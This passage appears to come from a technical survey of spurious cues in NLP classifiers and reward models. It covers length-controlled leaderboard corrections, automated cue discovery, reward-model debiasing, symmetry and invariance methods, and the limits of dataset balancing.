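### Adjusting the ranking

Length also distorts comparisons between language models. AlpacaEval has a language model compare a system's answers with a baseline's on 805 prompts, and such judges tend to favour the longer answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, left the judge alone and corrected its verdicts with a regression. It needs only the verdicts and the lengths of the answers. For a system $m$, a baseline $b$ and a prompt $x$, the model is

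$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the $\theta$ terms are the systems' general strengths, $\Delta\ell$ is the length difference between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The last term allows for prompts that are harder for one system than for another. Setting the length term to zero in the fitted model and averaging the predicted probabilities over all prompts gives an estimate of how often the system would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For example, suppose two systems are equally strong, with $\phi_m = 1$ and no prompt effects. If the first writes answers one standard deviation longer, it wins 68% of comparisons, and its adjusted win rate is 50%.

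Dubois and colleagues tested this by asking one version of GPT-4 to be brief or wordy. Its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and its adjusted win rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

Adjusting win rates for length can reverse a comparison between two models. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, a Llama-3-8B policy trained on GRM's preferences had an unadjusted win rate of 47.5%, compared with 40.2% for one trained on GRM with a length penalty. The policy trained with the penalty gave answers that were 28% shorter, and its length-adjusted win rate was higher, at 44.5% compared with 37.5%.

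Chatbot Arena's rankings come from human votes, but people respond to length and formatting too. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does Style Matter?*, added style to the Bradley-Terry model behind the rankings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \beta_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_k(A) - f_k(B)}{f_k(A) + f_k(B)}$$

The features $f_k$ are the numbers of tokens, headings, bold passages and lists in each answer, and the differences are standardised before fitting. The fitted $\theta$ values then rank the models as if their answers had the same style. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. A lead of one standard deviation in length thus multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.28.

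With this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Chatbot Arena made the style-controlled ranking its default in 2025. Researchers who use AlpacaEval now commonly report the length-controlled win rate, often alongside the unadjusted one.

Both regressions rely on comparisons in which length and content vary together. If a model's answers are long because they include useful detail, the regression can attribute some of that detail's value to length, and the adjusted ranking then underrates the model. The adjustment also doesn't change the models themselves, though it reduces the incentive to pad answers to rank higher on a leaderboard.

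### Finding cues that nobody listed

A developer can correct only for known cues, so several researchers have tried to automate the search for them. In the system that Ravuru and Srivastava used to find BERT's overlap cues, a language model proposes patterns without access to the labels. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for a text, and the system keeps a pattern only if it predicts a label in one part of the data and again in another. Editing the pattern out of examples then tests whether a classifier depends on it.

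This last step matters because a model doesn't necessarily use a strong association in the data. In MultiNLI, the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no", yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this pattern. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench 2, treating its preferred and rejected answers as the two labels. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns involved features such as length and formatting, and these patterns predicted rejection. In the factuality part, headings predicted whether an answer was preferred or rejected. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 proposed patterns was confirmed.

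They didn't test any reward model on these patterns, so the results show which cues could help a model on this benchmark, not which ones models use. Counting also can't show whether a pattern is a shortcut or part of the task. In the safety part, for example, an apologetic refusal had an odds ratio of 161, but refusing is often what a safety test is meant to reward.

*BiasReducer* automates a different decision, which of several known cues to correct on a new dataset. Its list has seven entries: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. For each one, the method learns a direction $C$ in the reward model's internal representation and prepares an edit to the final layer's weights:

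$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^{\top} C}{C^{\top} C}\,C$$

With a linear final layer, this is the same operation as Fein and colleagues' projection, applied to $w$ instead of $h$. The strength $\lambda$ is set to the value that changes the scores most while keeping the accuracy loss on ordinary preference pairs within a set limit. Given new answers and their scores, but no preferences, the method ranks the cues by how strongly the scores vary with each cue and how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies the top few edits. A sample of 100 answers per subset gave the same selection as the full set in 89% of trials.

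Editing five reward models raised their average accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs from 52.5% to 60.8%. On comparisons in which people had chosen the shorter or plainer answer, it rose from 32.8%, well below chance, to 50.8%, about chance. Penalizing elaborate answers more could produce gains on both tests, so policy training gives better evidence. When a Qwen3-4B policy was trained with the original Mistral-7B reward model, its answers averaged 331 words and a judge rated them 4.29 out of 10. With the edited reward model, they averaged 285 words and were rated 4.53. A Llama-3.2-3B policy's answers also got shorter, but their rating didn't change.

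Wang and colleagues don't specify a cue at all. They specify how the reward model's losses on a benchmark should change, and then calculate which training pairs to give more weight. The calculation uses many slightly different versions of the trained network. For a training pair $z$ and a benchmark loss $\phi$, the *susceptibility* is

$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi,\; \ell_z - L\big)$$

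where $\ell_z$ is the loss on that pair, $L$ is the average training loss, and the covariance is across the versions. If the versions that do relatively well on $z$ also tend to do well on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, $\chi_z$ is negative, and giving $z$ more weight should lower the loss on Hard. With these values for every training pair, one can solve for a set of weights that should produce the desired changes, at least when the changes are small.

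Their 14-point gain on Hard and equal loss on Easy came from a target designed to produce both. A finer target, which treated chat, code, maths and two kinds of safety prompt separately, raised Hard by 10.2 points, lowered Easy by 5.6 and left Normal about the same. But accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 77.4% to 73.1%. Weights calculated on a 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in versions with 2 and 27 billion parameters, which suggests the weights reflect something about the data and not just one network.

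Each of these corrections depends on a cue that a person, a language model or a benchmark has already specified. A target built from RM-Bench contains nothing about confident wording, because the benchmark doesn't vary tone. In Ravuru and Srivastava's system, a language model has to propose the cue and write it as a test that a program can run, which excludes most matters of tone and meaning. The mixed pairs that Liu and colleagues used for RRM come closest to an exception, because they cancel out every property that depends only on the answer, but the original pairs remain in the training data with their cues intact. Fein and colleagues had to build a measure of the style of particular language models before they could find that rewards vary with it.

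## Why no usable symmetry excludes these cues

A galaxy classifier with built-in rotational invariance can't use orientation as a cue, whatever its training data. The corrections for length bias in reward models don't guarantee that a model will ignore length. To guarantee that a model ignores a cue in text, a symmetry would have to meet two conditions.

The argument that ruled out orientation applies to any cue. Let $c(x)$ be the cue's value for input $x$. An invariant classifier can't respond to differences in $c$ between inputs in the same orbit, so a symmetry excludes a cue only if the cue varies within orbits. To do so without forcing errors, the correct output $y(x)$ must not vary within them:

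$$c(gx) \neq c(x)\ \text{ for some } g \text{ and } x, \qquad y(gx) = y(x)\ \text{ for all } g \text{ and } x$$

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways an imposed symmetry can relate to a task. The symmetry is *correct* if the transformed inputs could occur and have the expected labels. It is *incorrect* if some could occur but have other labels. It is *extrinsic* if the transformed inputs never occur, as when all the data lie on one circle and the transformation changes the circle's size. Inserting or deleting "not" usually gives another ordinary sentence with a different meaning, so a symmetry based on it would be incorrect. Inserting or deleting "the" mostly gives ungrammatical sentences, so that symmetry would be largely extrinsic and cause few errors on real text. In the paper's image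 experiments, extrinsic symmetries improved accuracy, especially when training data were scarce.

### Two cues that a symmetry can exclude

Some pairs of words can trade places without changing the answer. Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues (2022), in *Equi-Tuning*, use a group with two members. One is the identity, and the other, $g$, swaps "man" with "woman", "he" with "she" and so on throughout a text. Swapping twice restores the text, so $g$ is its own inverse. They applied this group to a small version of the language model GPT-2 by running it on both versions of a text and averaging the results:

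$$M_G(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(M(x) + g^{-1}M(gx)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's list of scores for every possible next word. The $g^{-1}$ swaps the gendered words back, so the average combines the score of "king" after "he is a" with the score of "queen" after "she is a". If the original model gives "doctor" a score of 4 after "the man worked as a" and 2 after "the woman worked as a", the averaged model gives it 3 after both. Strictly, this is *equivariance*, which means that swapping the gendered words in the input swaps their scores in the output. Invariance is the special case where the output stays the same.

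Basu and colleagues generated 500 texts per demographic group for each task and had a classifier rate how favourably each text described the person. Averaging across word swaps reduced the rating differences between men and women, and similar swaps reduced those for race and sexual orientation. GPT-2's ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed. The small differences that remained came from the classifier, which could rate a sentence differently when only "straight" and "gay" were swapped.

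The same gender swap preserves the label in NLI if it applies to both sentences. "A man is asleep" contradicts "The man is awake", and the contradiction remains if both sentences are about a woman. Swapping only in the hypothesis would turn many entailments into contradictions.

The gains can be large in an artificial language. SCAN is a set of commands such as "jump twice", which a network must translate into actions. In one test, the training data contain "jump" only as a command on its own, while other verbs appear in longer commands. An ordinary network got none of the longer "jump" commands right. After Basu and colleagues imposed a symmetry that swaps "jump" and "run", the network got 97.9% right. The symmetry is exact because the two verbs follow the same rules in SCAN.

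English is less regular, since "pregnant" should be more likely after "she is" than after "he is", and swapping "king" and "queen" makes a correct description of chess false. Basu and colleagues concede that sorting a whole vocabulary into paired and neutral words may be hard, so they offer a relaxed version that exempts a list of words, but it no longer guarantees anything about whole sentences. A follow-up, *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models* (Basu, Katdare and colleagues, 2023), found that weighting the versions of an input works better than plain averaging, which often works poorly without further training, probably because the original model handles some versions better than others.

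A symmetry is easier to define for punctuation. Joshi and colleagues planted a cue in MultiNLI by putting "!!" at the end of a quarter of the hypotheses and making 90% of those examples neutral. They didn't use a symmetry against it, but they could have used the operation that removes the "!!" if it is there and adds it if it isn't. This operation is its own inverse and changes no label, so averaging a classifier's output over both versions makes the cue useless.

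In both cases, someone had to know in advance that the change doesn't affect the answer. The guarantee also covers only the listed words and marks, so a model that can't distinguish "man" from "woman" can still infer gender from "beard".

### Cues that the answer depends on

Joshi and colleagues argue that many of the cues studied in language tasks are unlike "!!", because the correct label depends on them. They express this with two probabilities from causal inference. Let $x_i$ be a feature of a text, such as the word "not", and $x_{-i}$ the rest of the text. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label:

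$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \;\big|\; X_i = x_i,\ X_{-i} = x_{-i},\ Y = y\big)$$

The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that introducing the feature into an example with another label would produce label $y$:

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \;\big|\; X_i \neq x_i,\ X_{-i} = x_{-i},\ Y \neq y\big)$$

$Y(X_i = x_i)$ is the label the example would have if someone set the feature to $x_i$ and changed nothing else. Averaging over texts gives one probability of necessity and one probability of sufficiency for each feature and label. Both are low for an irrelevant cue, such as "!!" or a director's name in a film review. A *necessary cue* has a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. It doesn't determine the label by itself, but removing it would often change the label.

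Negation is a necessary cue. In one of their examples, the premise says that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis says that it "will not grow". Replacing "not" with "also" removes the contradiction. Lexical overlap is also a necessary cue. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Changing "doctor" to "guard", "actor" to "teacher" or "paid" to "liked" in the hypothesis reduces the overlap and makes the pair neutral. Only a near-synonym, such as "an actor" for "the actor", keeps the entailment. However, high overlap is not sufficient for entailment, as the HANS test set shows.

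An edit that changes one of these cues usually changes the correct output too, so a symmetry based on that edit fails the second condition.

### What a false symmetry costs

Wang and colleagues derived a limit on the accuracy of a classifier with an incorrect symmetry. The classifier must give every input in an orbit the same label, so the best it can do is to choose the orbit's most common correct label. If $p$ is the share of an orbit that has this label, and $c_p$ is the fraction of inputs in orbits with share $p$, then

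$$\text{accuracy} \;\le\; \sum_p c_p\, p$$

Their bound implies a minimum error rate for a model that is invariant to negation. Suppose that inserting or deleting "not" in the hypotheses of 100 invented NLI examples changes the correct label of 80. An invariant model, whatever its size or training data, gives the original and edited versions the same label, so it gets at least one wrong in each of those 80 pairs. That is at least 80 errors in 200 examples, or 40%. The formula gives the same result, with a maximum accuracy of $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1 = 60\%$.

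The calculation counts both versions equally. If the version without "not" is nine times as common in real text, a model that chooses the label that suits that version errs on only 8% of all inputs, but it mislabels 80% of the sentences with "not". *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) extends the bounds to such unequal frequencies and to tasks with numerical outputs. Calculating these bounds requires knowing how common each input is, which is rarely possible for text.

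Wang and colleagues tested their bound with pictures of three coloured ducks. A network received two pictures and had to classify which of eight rotations separated them. In one version, the experimenters reversed the direction of the labelled rotation whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. Rotating the whole scene can change which duck is on the left, so a rotation-invariant network can't detect when the label is reversed. Reversal doesn't change rotations of 0° and 180°, so the network can classify those two correctly, but at most half of the examples in the other six classes. That gives a ceiling of 62.5%, which the invariant network reached and an ordinary network exceeded.

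### Balancing and removing a necessary cue

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether other remedies work as well on necessary cues as on irrelevant ones. They trained RoBERTa-large only on pairs with more than 80% overlap, balanced so that every label was equally common, and tested it on pairs with less than 20% overlap. The model did poorly, especially on entailments, even though overlap had never predicted the label in its training data. In the equivalent test with "!!", accuracy changed little.

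They suggest that entailments with high and low overlap require different knowledge. With high overlap, a model may only need to know that a "whole week" is an "entire week", while with low overlap it may need to know that northern Canada is cold. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the model used overlap as a shortcut, but it illustrates why invariance to overlap is hard even to test, since changing the overlap also changes other parts of the problem.

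Their second experiment removed the cue from the network's internal representation by repeatedly applying the null-space projection that Fein and colleagues used on reward models. Each round found a direction that predicts the cue and deleted it. After about 300 rounds, a linear classifier could no longer recover most of the information about overlap, and accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap had fallen sharply. Deleting the information about "!!" did not significantly affect accuracy.

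Balancing doesn't remove a necessary cue from the representation either. Joshi and colleagues measured how compactly a simple classifier could encode a cue using the network's representation. A higher number means the cue is easier to extract. For overlap, a necessary cue, the figure was 3.5 with ordinary training and 3.6 after balancing. For "!!", an irrelevant cue, balancing reduced it from 47.6 to 10.2, but two methods that reweight examples instead of discarding them left it at 42.9 and 48.5.

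### Padding and its missing inverse

Length raises a different difficulty because additions to an answer don't form a group. They can be combined, but once "I hope this helps." has been added, no further addition will make the answer shorter again.

The missing inverse can be worked around, although this argument is inferred from the definitions and is not a published result. As with "!!", one can define a swap that removes the phrase if an answer ends with it and adds it otherwise. The swap is its own inverse on answers with at most one copy of the phrase at the end. Averaging a reward model's scores over both versions of an answer then removes any bonus for the phrase.

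This averaging removes the effect of the phrase but not of length. Suppose that a reward model scores answers only by length, at 0.01 points per token, and that the phrase has five tokens. After averaging, an answer with 100 other tokens scores 1.025 and one with 300 scores 3.025, whether or not they contain the phrase. The longer answer still leads by 2 points. Adding swaps for 20 phrases would give each answer over a million versions to average. Deleting all the listed phrases before scoring would take less compute, but a policy could still earn reward with an unlisted one.

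Padding doesn't leave quality exactly unchanged either. "I hope this helps" spoils an answer to someone who asked for a single word. The harm is usually tiny, but a symmetry has to hold for every combination of its transformations. Suppose each filler sentence lowers the true quality by 0.01 points, and we require the score to stay the same whenever one is added. Then an answer with 1,000 added filler sentences has to score as much as the original, although it is 10 points worse. Rotations don't cause this problem, because they leave the galaxy's class exactly the same.

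An approximate symmetry can still be useful within limits. Kim, Lechaume-Robert and von Lilienfeld (2026) found in *Approximate label symmetries improve data efficiency* that such symmetries let a model learn chemistry problems from fewer examples, but that its error stopped falling at a level set by how inexact the symmetry was. Assuming that one filler sentence doesn't change a response's quality might help a reward model in the same way.

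For hedges, even an approximate symmetry is wrong. Under the ranking by Fein and colleagues, adding "I'm not entirely sure" should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one. So how the score should change depends on whether the answer is correct, which the reward model is supposed to determine.

### Correct examples in a skewed sample

As Gururangan and colleagues noted, the fault behind annotation artifacts lies in the proportions of examples and not in any single one. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, describe this with a simple model of biased sampling for two labels. A writer thinks of examples in which a given word occurs equally often with each label. Whenever the word occurs with label 0, the writer rejects the example with probability $r$ and thinks of another. For every example with the word and label 1 that survives, $1-r$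 survive with label 0, so

$$p(y = 1 \,|\, \text{word}) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

With $r = 0.1$, the word goes with label 1 in 52.6% of cases, and with $r = 1$ it always does. Every example is still correct. Collecting more data from the same writer doesn't remove the bias, because the share settles at $1/(2-r)$ and not at one half. More data only makes the bias easier to detect. A share of 52.6% is about half a standard error from 50% if the word occurs 100 times, and more than five standard errors if it occurs 10,000 times.

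Gardner and colleagues applied this kind of test to SNLI and found many more biased words than a ranking by pointwise mutual information would suggest. These words include "for" and "to", which are associated with neutral hypotheses, and "there" and "near", which are associated with entailed ones. Given a single word as its whole input, a model trained on SNLI assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability, on average, when the word was one of the 50 most biased towards that label than when it was one of the 50 least biased. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

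A symmetry of the inputs can repair a fault in the sampling. The imaginary galaxies had vertical spirals and horizontal ellipticals only by an accident of sampling, and rotation fixes this by turning each example into correct examples that the sample lacks. For text, the question is whether anyone can produce the missing examples by rule.

A symmetry can sometimes exclude a cue. In SNLI, for example, "cat" signals contradiction. Swapping "cat" and "dog" in both the premise and the hypothesis keeps most labels, and a model with this symmetry can't treat a hypothesis about cats differently just because of the word. The swap must also exchange related words, such as "puppy" with "kitten" and "bark" with "meow", because "A puppy is running" entails "A dog is running" but not "A cat is running". Other cues have no natural partner. No fixed exchange of words turns a contradiction containing "nobody"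 into a contradiction without it, or a nine-token neutral hypothesis into a neutral one with five tokens.

### The symmetries of preference pairs

Preference data do have exact symmetries, such as swapping the order of the answers. A judge who prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ should still prefer it when the order is reversed. A language model acting as judge might use position as a cue, favouring whichever answer comes first, and averaging its verdicts over both orders prevents this.

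Requiring the verdict to reverse when the two answers are swapped doesn't rule out length as a cue. The swap also reverses the sign of the length difference, so a rule that always picks the longer answer meets the requirement. So does any other rule that scores each answer separately and picks the higher score. The Bradley-Terry model has this symmetry built in, and reward models trained with it still learn to favour longer answers.

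The other symmetry acts on the scores instead of the texts. A term that depends only on the prompt cancels out of every comparison between two answers. A length bonus depends on the answer, so it doesn't cancel. Both symmetries hold for every preference dataset regardless of what the answers contain, so they can't separate a good long answer from a padded one.

### A symmetry that exists but is no help

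It would be wrong to say that text tasks have no symmetry that excludes these cues. One always exists. This argument, too, is an inference from standard definitions. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook-length account of symmetry in neural networks, describes a symmetry as an invertible map that preserves some chosen structure, and notes that all the invertible maps of a set onto itself form a group. Suppose that every input has one correct label, and choose the labels as the structure to preserve:

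$$G_y = \{\, g : X \to X \text{ invertible},\ \ y(gx) = y(x) \text{ for all } x \,\}$$

These maps form a group because doing nothing preserves the labels, and so does combining two label-preserving maps or undoing one. For any two inputs with the same label, the group contains a map that swaps them and leaves everything else alone, so each orbit is the set of all inputs with a given label.

For example, a dataset might contain four NLI pairs, A to D, where A and B are entailments and C and D are not. A and C have high overlap, and B and D have low overlap. The group of label-preserving permutations has four members: do nothing, swap A and B, swap C and D, or do both swaps. A classifier that answers "entailment" when overlap is high treats A and B differently, so it isn't invariant. Neither is any other rule whose answers differ within a label. An invariant classifier must give A and B the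 same answer, and likewise C and D, so one labelled example from each class is enough to choose the right answers.

However, nobody can write this group down without first knowing which inputs share a label, which is nearly the whole task. By contrast, a program can rotate a photograph of a galaxy without any information about whether the galaxy is spiral or elliptical. The designer has to know only that orientation doesn't matter, which is true for every photograph. A symmetry is *usable* if people can state its transformations without the labels and have a general reason to believe that the transformations preserve the labels.

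A symmetry that exchanges paraphrases could remove negation without changing the label, but deciding which sentences to exchange is itself an NLI problem, because two sentences are paraphrases when each entails the other. A list of opposites, such as "not awake" and "asleep", would cover only a few sentences. For reward models, the corresponding step is to change an answer's length while keeping its quality, and checking that requires judging quality.

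Language models can now make many of these judgements well, and researchers already use them to write pairs that differ in one property. The resulting invariance is only as reliable as the rewriting, whereas rotation guarantees it by construction. Someone may still find a simple, label-free description of another part of the group. The examples of "man" and "woman" and of "cat" and "dog" suggest there are many small parts to find.

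### Making single words uninformative

Several researchers have looked for a general criterion that doesn't depend on transformations. Gardner and colleagues propose that in a test of language understanding, no single feature should carry any information about the label:

$$p(y \,|\, x_i) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \quad \text{for every feature } x_i$$

where $|Y|$ is the number of labels. They call tasks with this property *competency problems*. Their reason is that context can reverse the effect of any word. "Amazing" usually signals a positive review, but not after a negation or in a sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader wouldn't rely on the word alone.

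A symmetry needs edits that never change the label, but Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong independence assumptions, edits to a biased dataset remove the bias if they change the label half the time. They don't think real edits can satisfy these assumptions, and they offer the result as a guideline. Two existing sets of edits are consistent with it. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, edits changed the answer about 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no word in the edited questions predicted the answer. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the sentiment, and the edited reviews had about as many predictive words as the originals. This is expected, because if an editor changes "amazing" to "awful" and the label to negative, each word still goes with its usual label.

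In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) uses a toy grammar to argue that a word's correlation with the label is a poor guide to whether the correlation is harmful. Each sentence has a food, a verb phrase and an adjective, as in "The pizza was great" or "The sushi wasn't disappointing". Half the sentences are positive. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly pizza goes with positive sentences and sushi with negative ones. The parameter $\beta_+$ is the share of positive sentences that have no negation, and $\beta_-$ is the same share for negative sentences. The table gives the probability that a sentence is positive if it contains a certain kind of word, for an invented unbalanced case ($\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta_+ = 0.9$, $\beta_- = 0.8$) and for the balanced one ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta_+ = \beta_- = 0.5$).

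| Word | Unbalanced | Balanced | Does replacing it with its opposite change the sentiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza" | 75% | 50% | No |
| "wasn't" | 33% | 50% | Yes |
| "great" | 82% | 50% | Yes |

In the unbalanced case, "pizza" predicts the sentiment without affecting it. Neither "wasn't" nor "great" alone predicts the sentiment in the balanced case, although the sentiment depends on both. The grammar also determines which symmetries are usable. Whatever the probabilities are, exchanging "pizza" and "sushi" preserves every label, while exchanging "was" and "wasn't" reverses every label.

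Balance requires half of all sentences to contain a negation, which doesn't happen in ordinary language. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word will correlate with some label, and that identifying the correlations that matter requires knowledge of the task. Even the causal test doesn't distinguish "wasn't" from "great", because the sentiment depends on each in the same way, although people feel that a model should learn a sentiment for "great" and not for "wasn't".

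Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, add that balancing single words isn't enough. In their example training set of four phrases, "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative, so every word occurs once with each label. A model can still memorise the two-word phrases, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

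One could also balance pairs of words, then triples, and so on. But once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, nothing in the data predicts the label. Imposing too large a symmetry group has a similar result, because if every input falls in one orbit, an invariant function gives them all the same answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the shortcuts and keep the task learnable.

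They also doubt that anyone should want to reach it. If a question about the US president doesn't specify a year, a sensible reader assumes the present. A model needs such defaults, and each is a correlation that fails in some contexts. Roy Schwartz had earlier co-written *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, which suggested balancing artifacts across labels. The later paper still grants that balancing can reduce some artifacts.

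### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, keep the idea of invariance but drop the group. Let $Z$ be a property that shouldn't influence the prediction, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if $Z$ had had the value $z$, with everything that $Z$ doesn't affect held fixed. A predictor is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if

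$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z \text{ and } z'$$

Here $z$ is a value, not a transformation, so the definition needs no inverses. But each text exists in only one version, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy on ordinary data. These conditions depend on how the data arose. If the label came first and someone wrote the text to fit it, as in SNLI and MultiNLI, predictions must be independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label. If the text came first and the label depends on it, predictions must be independent of $Z$ overall, provided that the link between $Z$ and the label comes from a common cause and not from data selection. Training can penalize violations of either condition, but satisfying them doesn't guarantee counterfactual invariance.

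On MultiNLI, with $Z$ recording whether the hypothesis contained a negation word, the within-label penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, with little loss of accuracy overall. The overall penalty brought no improvement. One likely reason is that even a perfect classifier violates the overall condition, though it satisfies the within-label one, because it correctly predicts "contradiction" more often when there is a negation.

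Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual invariance is the wrong goal for necessary cues, which seems to conflict with this success, but they consider a different change to the text than Veitch and colleagues do. Joshi and colleagues replace "not", keep the other words and ask what the label becomes. In the causal model that Veitch and colleagues use for MultiNLI, the label comes first and stays fixed, and the counterfactual text is the contradiction that the worker would have written without a negation. For the bamboo seller, it might be "A woman is giving her sticks away". This sentence lies in the same orbit of the label-preserving group as the original, but a writer must know the label to produce it.

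In most preference data, the answers come before the judgement, which suggests that the overall condition applies. ODIN and FiMi-RM enforce a version of it for length, although a perfect reward model could violate it if better answers tend to be longer. Veitch and colleagues give a similar example, in which enthusiastic customers write longer, more detailed reviews that other customers find more helpful. They prove that a counterfactually invariant predictor can lose information that would be useful in every setting. Invariance avoids this loss only when the association is *purely spurious*, meaning roughly that $Z$ and the part of the text it doesn't influence together contain everything relevant to the label.

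### Keeping every symmetry that the data don't contradict

Mouli and Ribeiro (2021), in *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, ask whether training can discover which symmetries hold. The designer lists candidate groups of transformations, such as rotations, vertical flips and exchanges of colour channels. Ordinary training doesn't make a model invariant to any of these unless the data include transformed examples. Mouli and Ribeiro instead assume every listed invariance unless it makes the model fit the training data noticeably worse. A classifier for all ten digits would have to give up invariance to half-turns, because it needs to distinguish 6 from 9.

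The method splits the possible weights of a network's neurons into components, each invariant to a different set of candidate groups. A penalty favours the components with the most invariances, and the designer chooses the strongest penalty that keeps accuracy on held-out data within 5% of the best. In twelve tasks with digit images and sequences of integers, the method selected suitable invariances even though the training data contained no transformed examples to support them.

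The method still needs a list of usable groups to choose from, so it doesn't help find one for length or negation. Mouli and Ribeiro also assume that curators include variety where it matters to the label, so a lack of variety is evidence that a property is irrelevant. For example, photographs mostly show objects upright because people don't need to see them upside down to label them.

NLI workers left things out for other reasons, and MultiNLI contains very few counterexamples to the overlap heuristic even though word order affects the label. If a designer added "exchange the subject and object of the hypothesis" to the candidate symmetries, very few training examples would contradict it, so the method would probably keep it. The resulting model couldn't distinguish "the doctors visited the lawyer" from "the lawyer visited the doctors".
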